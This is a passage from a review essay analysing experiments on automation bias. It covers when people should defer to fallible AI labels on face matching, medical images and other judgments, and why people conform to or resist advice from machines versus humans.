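The same arithmetic gives a general rule. An accuracy of p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 95% is 19 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. When a person with accuracy p disagrees with an aid with accuracy a:

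- log-odds that the person is right = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[a / (1 − a)]

The person should overrule the aid if the result is positive and follow it if the result is negative. For the 95% person, the result is ln 19 − ln 4 = 2.94 − 1.39, or about 1.6. For the 70% person, it is 0.85 − 1.39, or about −0.5.

A person who is 70% accurate without the algorithm would improve to 80% by accepting every label, even though they would follow 100% of the wrong ones. A person who is 95% accurate without it would fall to 80% by doing the same.

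A blurred picture can mislead both the person and the aid, so in practice their errors are rarely independent. When the two disagree, this affects how much more often one is right than the other, but not which one is right more often. That is always the one with the higher total score, because the number of pictures only the person gets right, minus the number only the aid gets right, equals the difference between their total scores.

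A person's average accuracy also isn't the best figure to use for p. Someone who is right on 70% of pictures may be nearly certain about a few of them, and should keep those answers and defer to the aid on the rest. A person who can tell which answers to keep may do better than either the person or the aid alone.

In Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, the simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 images (83%). People who weren't shown its labels were right on about 94% of the images it got wrong. So overruling the AI was the better policy, even for someone who knew only its overall accuracy.

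### Matching strangers' faces

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is easy if the face is familiar. With strangers, average accuracy is often only 70–80% (Mueller, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches*). The task matters at automated passport gates, where software compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph and an officer is supposed to catch its mistakes.

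In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) imitated that job with 210 pairs of faces and 30 students in each of three experiments. Every pair had the label "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved". The researchers told students that most labels were right but some weren't. They asked students to ignore the labels in Experiment 1 and to check each pair carefully in Experiment 2.

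The "unresolved" pairs are the closest thing to an unaided baseline, but an imperfect one, because students saw them mixed in with labelled pairs, which may have affected how they judged faces in general.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) analyzed the answers of 343 volunteers who judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. A separate group of 120 saw the pairs without labels. The others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people", and believed that either a computer or another person had made that decision. Each pair had each label for about half of these volunteers, so about half the labels were wrong.

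The table gives the percentage of pairs that people judged correctly. For Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, "no advice" means an "unresolved" label.

| Experiment | Faces shown | No advice | Wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann 1 (ignore labels) | Same person | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| | Two people | 63% | 61% | 69% |
| Fysh and Bindemann 2 (check carefully) | Same person | 74% | 66% | 85% |
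| | Two people | 69% | 48% | 70% |
| Howard and colleagues | Same person | 70% | 66% | 72% |
| | Two people | 81% | 75% | 83% |

In five of the six rows, wrong labels added between 2 and 8 percentage points of error. That is less than the 13 to 30 points in the 2023 tissue-sample experiments, even though the faces were much harder to judge. In the sixth row, from Experiment 2, labels that said two different people were the same person added 21 points. At a border, that mistake would let an impostor through. But the 21-point figure is based on only 90 answers, because just 15 of the 210 pairs showed two different people and each student saw only three of those with a wrong label.

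In Experiment 3, Fysh and Bindemann tried to make students trust the labels by telling them whether their answer was right after each of the first 70 pairs, and by including no wrong labels among the first 140. In the last 70 pairs, accuracy was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones when the faces matched, and 39 points lower when they didn't. The gaps in Experiment 2 were about 20 points. The increase fits the idea that people check less when labels have been reliable, but the 39-point gap depends on only one wrongly labelled pair per student. Both gaps also combine the harm from wrong labels with the help from right ones.

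In the first two experiments, "same" and "different" labels were right 75% of the time, and students were right on about 75% of the "unresolved" pairs. The log-odds rule therefore gives the label and the student's own judgment about equal weight, so a student who disagreed with a label had no strong reason to prefer either answer.

The tie holds only if the two answers are equally common, and here they weren't. With 195 matching pairs and 15 mismatched ones, the odds that any pair matched were 13 to 1. This adds a third term to the rule, ln 13 or 2.56, in favour of "same". A student who knew this would usually have been right to accept a "same" label even when the faces looked different. A border officer also sees few impostors, but missing one does far more harm than delaying an honest traveller, so the officer shouldn't always act on the most probable answer.

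### Moving the bar or looking away

A wrong label could lower accuracy by stopping people from looking properly at the faces, or by changing how similar two faces have to look before people call them the same. Howard and colleagues measured these two effects separately using signal detection theory, a standard method in perception research.

The first measure, sensitivity, is how well people tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Howard and colleagues calculated it from how often people correctly said "same" and how often they wrongly did. It was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, and the margins of error overlapped. The second measure, the criterion, is how much similarity a person requires before saying "same". It was 0.27 with "different" labels and 0.05 with "same" labels, a clear difference. The labels mostly changed how much similarity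 people required, and there is little sign that people looked less carefully.

Someone who followed the log-odds rule would also show this pattern, because they would treat the label as one more piece of evidence and let a "same" label make up for a little missing resemblance. The size of the shift roughly indicates how much weight people gave the labels. In the usual model, with bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the ideal gap between the two criteria is twice the label's log-odds divided by the sensitivity. A gap of 0.22 with a sensitivity of about 1.3 implies log-odds of 0.14, which would be the right weight for labels that were correct 54% of the time.

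The labels were right half the time, so on average the volunteers gave them only slightly more weight than they deserved. This may have been luck, since the volunteers had no obvious way to tell how accurate the labels were. The small average could also come from a few people who followed the labels closely and many who ignored them.

People differ in accuracy, so it is hard to give everyone the same advice about labels. Carragher and Hancock (2022) report that individual passport officers have scored between 57% and 95% on face matching. If an aid is right 80% of the time, an officer who scores 57% should usually defer to it when they disagree, while one who scores 95% should usually overrule it. Telling both officers to "trust your own judgement" would help the more accurate one but hurt the less accurate one.

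### Similar animals and large crowds

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, found much larger effects with other difficult images. Their 175 participants, recruited through email lists, Reddit and Facebook, had to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars or beavers and marmots, and decide which of two photographs showed more people. The recommendations, including the wrong ones, came from real image models, but the researchers picked the questions by hand so that half of the recommendations were wrong.

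On the questions the model got wrong, people without advice answered correctly 58% of the time for animals and 71.4% of the time for crowds. Accuracy fell to 21.9% and 35.4% among people who saw the model's wrong recommendation, so they followed it 78% and 65% of the time.

The same people did both tasks with the same share of wrong advice, so comparing the two comes fairly close to isolating the effect of difficulty. People followed wrong advice 13 points more often on the harder task, but their error rate without advice was also higher by almost exactly that amount. The excess error over the unaided baseline was 36 points on both tasks.

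The results don't show whether harder images made people more willing to give up a correct answer. The share of correct answers overturned seems to rise with difficulty, from at least 50% for crowds to at least 62% for animals. But people made so many errors unaided that the true shares could be as high as 90% for crowds and 100% for animals.

### Was it a mistake to trust the models?

Suresh and colleagues conclude that people trust machine recommendations when they shouldn't. That is true of the recommendations in the experiment, which were right half the time. An aid with that accuracy has log-odds of zero, so anyone who does better than chance should ignore it.

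But participants had good reason to think the recommendations were better than that. Some questions came with videos about the model, including one that gave its accuracy (from 72% to about 90%) on that kind of image. Participants working alone answered 59% of all the animal questions correctly. By the log-odds rule, someone with that accuracy who believed the video should have followed the model. The stated accuracy was real, but the researchers had chosen questions that the model got wrong much more often than usual.

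With correct recommendations, people were right about 90% of the time on both tasks. Assuming they kept responding to advice in the same way, we can estimate from the published accuracies that advice would have improved their overall accuracy if it was right more than about 54% of the time for animals and 66% for crowds. Both models exceeded those thresholds when the researchers tested them on a wider set of images. Recommendations that were right 80% of the time would have raised accuracy from 59% to about 77% for animals and from 72% to about 79% for crowds.

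This calculation assumes that people would respond to ordinary questions as they did to the selected ones. Still, it shows how a following rate of 78% can be compatible with a large net benefit. On an easy task, where people are already almost always right, the same rate could only do harm.

### Information about the model

Participants didn't adjust their trust as the rule requires. The accuracy stated in a video did not correlate with how often its viewers followed the model. Other videos described the training data, the model's design and its output for the particular image. People who watched any of the four kinds agreed with the recommendations more, including the wrong ones. When participants had to watch all the videos, agreement was 8 points higher on the crowd task than when they saw only the recommendation. On the animal task it was 3.7 points higher, which could easily be chance.

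In the study by Suresh and colleagues, participants rejected wrong recommendations more often when there was a visible problem, such as a dark or blurry photograph or a model output that gave both animals a very low probability. On the animal task, they rejected 28% of these recommendations, compared with 15% of wrong recommendations that looked normal. On the crowd task, the figures were 41% and 30%. Even so, participants were right much less often than people who had no recommendation.

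The nineteen participants who scored highly on tests of both mathematics and machine learning were somewhat better than most other groups at resisting wrong recommendations, although they were no better at the tasks without advice. Watching the video about the model's output tended to make participants with weaker mathematics accept the doubtful recommendations more often. Most comparisons within these groups were too small to be statistically reliable.

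It is unclear why wrong advice lowered accuracy by 36 points here but by only about 5 in the study by Howard and colleagues, since unaided accuracy was similar for crowds (72%) and faces (75%). When Howard and colleagues asked some volunteers whether they trusted themselves to identify a person, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those asked about a computer. People probably have less faith in their ability to compare the size of two crowds. If so, the effect of wrong advice depends partly on how difficult people believe a task to be, as well as on how often they get it wrong. Neither study tested this, and the answer formats also differed. Howard and colleagues used a seven-point scale of certainty, which let people move towards a label without switching to the other answer.

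### Friendly and enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In the easier rounds, they had ten seconds and could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Participants answered alone, then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

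In the main result, cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The totals behind these percentages, 516 and 1,592 trials, seem to include trials with correct advice, so the percentages don't measure the share of incorrect advice that people followed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes roughly 519 rounds with AI advice. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580. The advice was correct in around half of those rounds.

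Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model on the wrong-advice trials alone, which gave rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' rate is still less than half the public's, but both are about twice the headline figures.

These rates count only people who switched to the wrong answer, so they leave out anyone who had misidentified the aircraft from the start and already agreed with the wrong advice. In five practice rounds with no time limit, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon roughly 11% of their correct answers and the public 35%.

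Accuracy of 52% is barely better than tossing a coin. By the log-odds rule, someone that accurate should follow almost any competent aid, so the public's switches weren't necessarily poor judgement. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' lower switching rate as a sign of better-calibrated trust, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may have contributed. A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at recognizing the aircraft and had more reason to keep their answers.

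The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which counts against that explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have been incomplete. The groups also differed in other ways, including when they were surveyed (the public in 2022, the cadets in 2025).

The cadets' use of information about the source is better evidence of calibration. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Under the rule, people should give more weight to a better-tested source.

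People can also get hard images wrong by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report this "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials in both groups, but their count seems to include people who were already right and had no need to switch. They counted 718 cases among the public, which is about 90% of the roughly 800 trials with correct advice. For all 718 to be real rejections, people's first answers would have had to be wrong in about 90% of those trials.

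### Radiologists reading mammograms

Professional training raises accuracy on difficult images, but it doesn't remove the effect of wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested radiologists with different amounts of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and believed that a newly developed AI had suggested a category for each one. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

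Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the higher figures must come from cases where the advice was correct. They don't measure what radiologists can do alone, even though Sánchez writes that accuracy "fell" from the higher figures to the lower ones. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) also attributes the difference in performance to whether the AI's prediction was correct.

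The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists therefore overstates the harm from wrong suggestions relative to working alone. If, for example, they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without help, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 40 points and correct ones would have raised it by 20. Unless the researchers rotated the wrong suggestions among the images, some of the gap could also reflect how hard the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were.

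Even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for only 45.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. BI-RADS has several categories, so some of their errors may not have matched the suggestion. Sánchez also points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would produce, and that no patient depended on the answers.

### Reader studies with an unaided comparison

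In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers, apparently three at each of three levels of experience, looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. In some cases the AI had marked a harmless variation, such as a widening where a small artery branches off.

Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with its false marks. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

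The three groups were equally accurate on these cases when they worked alone, so the difficulty of the images can't explain why they responded so differently. Experts may be better at recognizing a harmless variation once someone points to it, or more willing to contradict the AI. But with only three readers at each level, one unusual reader could account for much of the pattern. "Unremarkable" was also the lowest point on a rating scale, so a slight increase in suspicion counted as an error.

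An AI can also give wrong advice by failing to flag something, and people who miss it as a result make an omission error. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. In the face-matching result, by contrast, labels seemed to change people's threshold without reducing their attention. The task may explain the difference. Both faces are in plain view, but a reader has to search a mammogram for a small abnormality, and a system that marks nothing gives no reason to search longer.

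Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) studied physicians who judged chest X-rays with correct or incorrect advice. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that physicians in this study were significantly less accurate when the advice was incorrect, whichever source they believed it came from. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, comparing correct with incorrect advice doesn't show how much less accurate physicians were with incorrect advice than they would have been with none.

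### Who loses most from a fallible aid?

The aneurysm readings suggest that experience protects people, but an older study of computer-aided detection suggests otherwise. Povyakalo and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, found that the software raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best.

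The log-odds rule explains both findings. Weak readers gain from an aid that is better than they are, even if they follow some of its errors. Strong readers have more correct answers to lose, so they should give the same aid less weight. They will lose the most if they give it as much weight as everyone else does. Experts who keep to their own judgement, as the three in the aneurysm study did, lose nothing. An average over all readers could hide both effects.

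In routine work, the balance also depends on how often the aid is wrong. MASAI, a Swedish trial reported by Sánchez, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammography screening or to screening in which radiologists had AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and reading took 44% less work. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial compared whole screening methods, so radiologists may well have followed the AI's errors in some cases while finding more cancers overall.

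## Do people follow a machine more than they follow other people?

Two kinds of experiment seem to give opposite answers. In one, researchers show everyone the same advice on a screen and change only the label saying where it came from. People tend to follow the advice more if they think an algorithm produced it, as Liel and Zalmanson's image-labelling workers did. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study, however, wrong advice misled physicians under either label. In the other kind, researchers repeat Asch's line task with robots in place of the other students. Adults who conform to a group of people usually don't conform to a group of robots.

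### Identical advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them guess again. Some participants read that the estimate was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. The others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only took the average.

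The usual measure in these experiments is how far people move towards the advice:

- weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The average was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. At those averages, a person who first guessed 140 pounds would change the guess to about 150 with the algorithm label and 147 with the human label.

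These numbers don't measure how often people follow wrong advice. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so moving towards the advice usually made people more accurate. A stranger's weight is also hard to judge from a picture. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is much the same choice an image labeller faces when they disagree with a recommendation.

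Counting people in a photograph is closer to image labelling, because it has a right answer that people can try to check. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) used this task in three preregistered experiments with 1,500 people in total, reported in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

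People gave advice 0.11 more weight when it was labeled as an algorithm's in Experiment 1, where each person saw one source, and 0.07 more in Experiment 2, where each person saw both. In all three experiments, the algorithm's advantage was a little under 0.04 larger on difficult photographs. Bogert and colleagues attribute the whole advantage in Experiment 2 to the difficult photographs.

The advice in those two experiments was always the true count. In Experiment 3, half of the advice was double the true count, and people gave this bad advice less weight. That weight fell by about 0.11 for the crowd and by more than 0.14 for the algorithm. Bad advice probably still carried slightly more weight when it came from the algorithm, because the algorithm label had an advantage of about 0.06 in that experiment and the extra drop was only about 0.035.

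### Asch's line task with robots

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues gave Asch's 18 line comparisons to 60 adults. Twenty worked alone, 20 sat with three people secretly working for the experimenters, and 20 sat with three Nao robots, which are humanoid and 58 centimetres tall. Everyone answered aloud, with the participant last. On 12 of the comparisons, the three people or robots all named the same wrong line.

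The human groups clearly lowered accuracy on those 12 comparisons, and 83% of the errors people made when with them matched the group's answer. The robots had no detectable effect on accuracy. With so few participants, Vollmer and colleagues had a 78% chance of detecting a medium to large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

Earlier experiments had given similar results. In *A peer pressure experiment*, Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues (2014) found that human groups swayed adults but a group of four Nao robots didn't. *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) reports that Shiomi and Hagita also found no significant conformity to robots on Asch's line task, whether or not the robots synchronized their movements. Shiomi and Hagita compared people facing the robots only with people working alone, so their experiment can't show whether a human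 group would have swayed people more.

Children responded differently. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children aged seven to nine, who were right 87% of the time alone and 75% of the time with three robots, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*. About 74% of the children's errors on the critical trials matched the robots' answer. If the 75% refers to those trials, the children followed the robots about 19% of the time. The experiment didn't test children alongside human peers, so it doesn't show whether robots or peers would have influenced them more.

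The finding that adults resist robots may also depend on the make-up of the group. Vollmer and colleagues had put one person among several robots. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, objected that a robot is more likely to be outnumbered by people. They studied that arrangement and concluded that a social robot can produce normative conformity in adults.

### Machines that adults did follow

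Adults also conform to groups of robots when the task has no obvious answer. Salomons and colleagues had 30 people play a game with three small robots. Players chose which of six whimsical drawings best fitted a word such as "irony". Half the participants saw how many players had picked each drawing before making a final choice.

In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots picked a reasonable drawing that differed from the participant's. People who could see this switched to the robots' choice 29% of the time, compared with 6% for people who couldn't. In one of the six rounds, every participant had chosen the same drawing, and none switched.

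Unlike Asch's majority, the robots turned out to be right in half of these rounds, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. The study also had no group with human players. The tasks were so different that the similar rates, 29% here and 36.8% in Asch's study, don't show that robots are nearly as influential as people.

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports even more conformity on general-knowledge questions. In a 2022 experiment, 72 students at Heidelberg University answered 23 multiple-choice questions alone, then again after seeing three bots' choices. The instructions explicitly identified the other players as bots, though each had a nickname and a computer-generated face.

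The conformity score averaged 63.4%. It is the share of possible switches to the bots' answer minus the share of possible switches away from it. Students who had known fewer answers on their own conformed more. However, students may not have kept the machine label in mind. When the researchers later asked them to describe the "others" they had played with, about 90% didn't call them bots. This experiment had no human advisers either.

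### Easy and difficult tasks

Differences in task difficulty might reconcile these findings. In *Social influences in the digital era*, Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022) reviewed earlier experiments and noted that people tended not to conform to machines when there was a clear right answer, but were more likely to when the task was ambiguous. The studies also used different machines, instructions and ways of answering, so these differences may have contributed to the pattern.

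Experiments that varied difficulty support only part of this explanation. Bogert and colleagues found that the algorithm's advantage was smaller on easy photographs, but people still didn't prefer the crowd. Brandstetter and colleagues used both ambiguous and unambiguous lines, and the robots didn't sway people on either. Liel and Zalmanson's workers also favoured machine advice on images that were supposed to be easy. Difficulty may explain why a machine's advantage shrinks, but it doesn't explain why people were more influential than machines in the robot experiments.

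Whether people follow a machine more than a person may depend more on what the task seems to require than on how hard it is. In one experiment by Riva and colleagues, 156 people saw between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds, then saw one estimate from an AI and one from a person. One estimate was 15% too high and the other 15% too low, and the researchers switched which source gave which estimate between groups. On average, people's answers were closer to the AI's estimate, differing from it by 26% of their own answer, compared with 31% for the person's estimate. When asked which source was more accurate, 121 chose the AI and 21 the person, although the two were equally wrong.

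A second experiment used evocative drawings instead of dots. For each drawing, 102 people saw two descriptions, one supposedly from an AI and one from a person, and marked a point between the two on an 11-point scale. This time people leaned slightly towards the human description. Their average answer was 4.74 points from the human end and 5.26 from the AI end, about a quarter of a point from the middle.

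The reversal between dots and drawings comes from comparing two separate experiments. Hertz and Wiese (2018), as described by Riva and colleagues, varied both the task and the source within one experiment. Their participants saw earlier answers from a person, a robot or a computer. They conformed to all three about equally on an analytical task, but more to the person on a social task. Judging the length of a line takes little social skill, so this result doesn't explain why participants conform more to people than to robots on Asch's task.

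### One adviser or several

The robots were in groups of three or four, while a label on a screen usually comes from a single source. That makes the conflict harder to explain, because larger groups normally have more influence. A single human opponent rarely misled Asch's students. Vicente and Matute's single simulated AI misled people much more often, though the tissue samples were harder to judge than Asch's lines.

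Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, varied the number of AI advisers. Their 348 online workers used profiles of real people to predict facts about them, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered alone, then received advice from one, three or five AIs, each right on 70% of the test cases, and could change their answer. People made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to go along with them.

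A dissenter had a similar effect in Asch's experiments, but here social pressure needn't be the cause. Suppose a worker who is right 65% of the time disagrees with a unanimous panel of three AIs, each right 70% of the time. If all their errors are independent and both answers are equally common, the log-odds rule from the previous section gives the panel an 87% chance of being right (3 × 0.85 − 0.62 ≈ 1.92). If one AI sides with the worker, the chance that the other two are right falls to 56%. Workers should therefore follow a unanimous panel much more readily than a divided one.

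But Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same errors. If so, their agreement was weaker evidence than the calculation implies, and workers who treated them as independent would have trusted them too much. The researchers also controlled only the number of AIs. Whether the AIs agreed depended on the case, so the questions they agreed on may have differed in difficulty from those they disagreed on.

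The workers judged written profiles, not pictures, and all their advice came from AIs. The study shows that the number of AI advisers matters, but it doesn't show whether adding an AI has more or less influence than adding a person.

### Visible mistakes

The robots in the line task gave an obviously wrong answer on 12 of 18 comparisons, so people may have stopped believing them. By contrast, Logg and colleagues' algorithm was almost exactly right, and Bogert and colleagues' was exactly right in two of their three experiments.

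Vollmer and colleagues' human groups made the same mistakes as the robots, so a poor record can explain the gap only if people forgive other people more readily. There is some evidence that they do. Logg and colleagues describe experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, but were more tolerant of another participant's mistakes. In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, people also penalized bad advice more heavily when it came from an algorithm, but not enough to reverse their preference for algorithmic advice.

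The drawing game also suggests that errors reduce a machine's influence. After switching to the robots' choice, people switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time if that choice had been right and 29% of the time if it had been wrong. These percentages are rough, since 15 people with six critical rounds each produced only about 26 switches.

### Answering in front of others

The robot experiments also differ from the labelling experiments in who hears the answer. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who disagreed with the human group had to say so aloud in front of that group. Disagreeing with three small robots is probably less awkward. Someone who clicks on an answer at home doesn't contradict anyone in person, whether the advice comes from a machine or a crowd.

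Experiments with human advisers support the idea that an audience matters. Vollmer and colleagues note that people who write their answers privately tend to resist the group. Riva and colleagues describe an online version of Asch's line task by Coppolino Perfumi and colleagues (2019), in which the group had little normative influence. The conflicting findings may therefore arise less because robots have unusually little influence than because people are unusually persuasive in person.

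The physical robots may have had a second disadvantage. Vollmer and colleagues told adults that the research was about visual discrimination in humans and robots, so participants could reasonably have concluded that the robots' eyesight was being tested too. An algorithm "trained on 5000 images" sounds more like an expert. Hertz and Wiese compared a robot with a computer, but researchers would have to vary a machine's apparent skill and its body separately to know which matters.

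Presence and privacy are therefore plausible explanations, but so far the evidence comes from comparing different studies. A direct test would put the same clearly wrong labels on easy pictures, attribute them to either a person or an AI, and have participants answer either privately or aloud in front of the adviser. If the audience explains human advisers' greater influence, participants should follow the person more than the AI when they answer aloud, but not when they answer privately.

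## Why do people accept advice that contradicts what they see?

A worker who accepts the label "cat" for a photograph of a dog may trust the algorithm more than their own eyes, or may barely have looked at the photograph. They may also feel uneasy about disagreeing, or choose the answer that seems most likely to get them paid. All four reasons lead to the same answer, so researchers can't tell them apart just from how often people follow the advice.

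### Four explanations

In the 1950s, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence. Informational influence is the wish to "accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality" (quoted in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, 2024), and normative influence is the wish to meet another's expectations. According to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), normative influence is more likely to appear when others are watching, while informational influence can change a person's private beliefs.

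When a picture is easy, people must trust an AI a lot for informational influence to change their answer. By the log-odds rule, someone who is 99% sure they see a dog should defer to a machine only if they believe it is right more than 99% of the time. Some workers may trust an AI that much. Others may suspect that they have misunderstood the task, as people might when asked to identify an unfamiliar disease.

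A simpler explanation is that people save effort by accepting the label without properly inspecting the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. But a heavier workload doesn't always make people rely on a machine. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that some overloaded users follow an AI to avoid thinking while others stop using it, and that nobody yet understands why. Findings on time pressure are also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more when hurried and another in which they relied on it less.

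Normative pressure may lead people to accept a label they know is wrong because contradicting it feels uncomfortable. Liel and Zalmanson's mediation result supports this explanation, but it's unclear whether a machine can exert this pressure, since it has no feelings to hurt and can't exclude anyone from a group.

Paid online work gives people further reasons to agree. Workers who receive a fixed fee per task earn more per hour by working faster. The requester, who posts the task, may be able to reject the work, so an experienced worker may try to guess which answer the requester wants. These reasons overlap with the other explanations, because low pay can encourage people to save effort and the threat of rejection can make disagreement uncomfortable.

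### Observations that would separate them

The table shows what each explanation predicts when someone follows a wrong label on an easy picture.

| Observation | The machine knows better | Saved effort | Discomfort at disagreeing | Paid online work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Normal, or long if the person notices a conflict | Short | Normal or long | Short if speed pays |
| Eye tracking | Looks at the picture | Barely looks | Looks at the picture | Depends on the hurry |
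| Confidence in the answer | High | High only if the person trusts the label | Low | Low if the person agrees to protect their pay |
| Making answers private | Little change | Little change | Less following | Less following if it removes the risk of rejection |
| Paying for accuracy | Little change | Less following | Less following if the bonus outweighs the discomfort | Less following |
| Attention checks | Passes | Often fails | Passes | May fail when hurrying |

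None of these measures is decisive alone. Short response times suggest that people didn't look carefully, but long ones don't show that they did. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more when it explained them, and much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. They took longest to answer in the condition with the most persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the full explanation was on the screen.

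People's confidence can indicate whether they believe advice or follow it reluctantly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When people weren't paid for accuracy, their mean confidence was 75.9 with access to the advice and 29.6 without it, although they were less accurate with it. That looks more like belief than reluctant agreement. But given their low confidence without the advice, people evidently didn't know most of the answers, so the result doesn't show that advice can make people confident in an answer that contradicts what they clearly see.

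### Checking an AI's reading of company tables

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these predictions on a pre-annotation task that involved reading tables rather than classifying images. In the study, 2,784 Prolific workers checked greenhouse-gas emissions values against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value for one year and one type of emissions, "according to the AI", and asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, modelling the errors on ones that a language model had made.

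Each worker checked ten tables for £1.95. The researchers randomly varied three conditions:

- The AI's first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers who marked a value as wrong either had to enter the right one or didn't.
- Half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, where four of the AI's values were wrong and three were right.

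Workers accepted some kinds of wrong values more often than others. They missed 18% of simple copying errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 23% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. They missed 69% of the errors that they had to apply the task's rules to spot. If the four wrong values in the scored tables were one of each kind (wrong digit, wrong year, wrong type and broken rule), workers accepted about a third of them overall.

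Of these figures, the 18% comes closest to measuring how often people follow clearly wrong advice, since workers only had to compare two numbers. But nobody did the task without the AI's values, so there is no unaided baseline for calculating the excess error. People are also more likely to make honest mistakes when finding the right cell in a table than when recognizing a dog.

### The cost of saying "incorrect"

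When workers had to correct any AI value they rejected, they accepted more wrong values, as the saved-effort explanation predicts, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for workers' characteristics.

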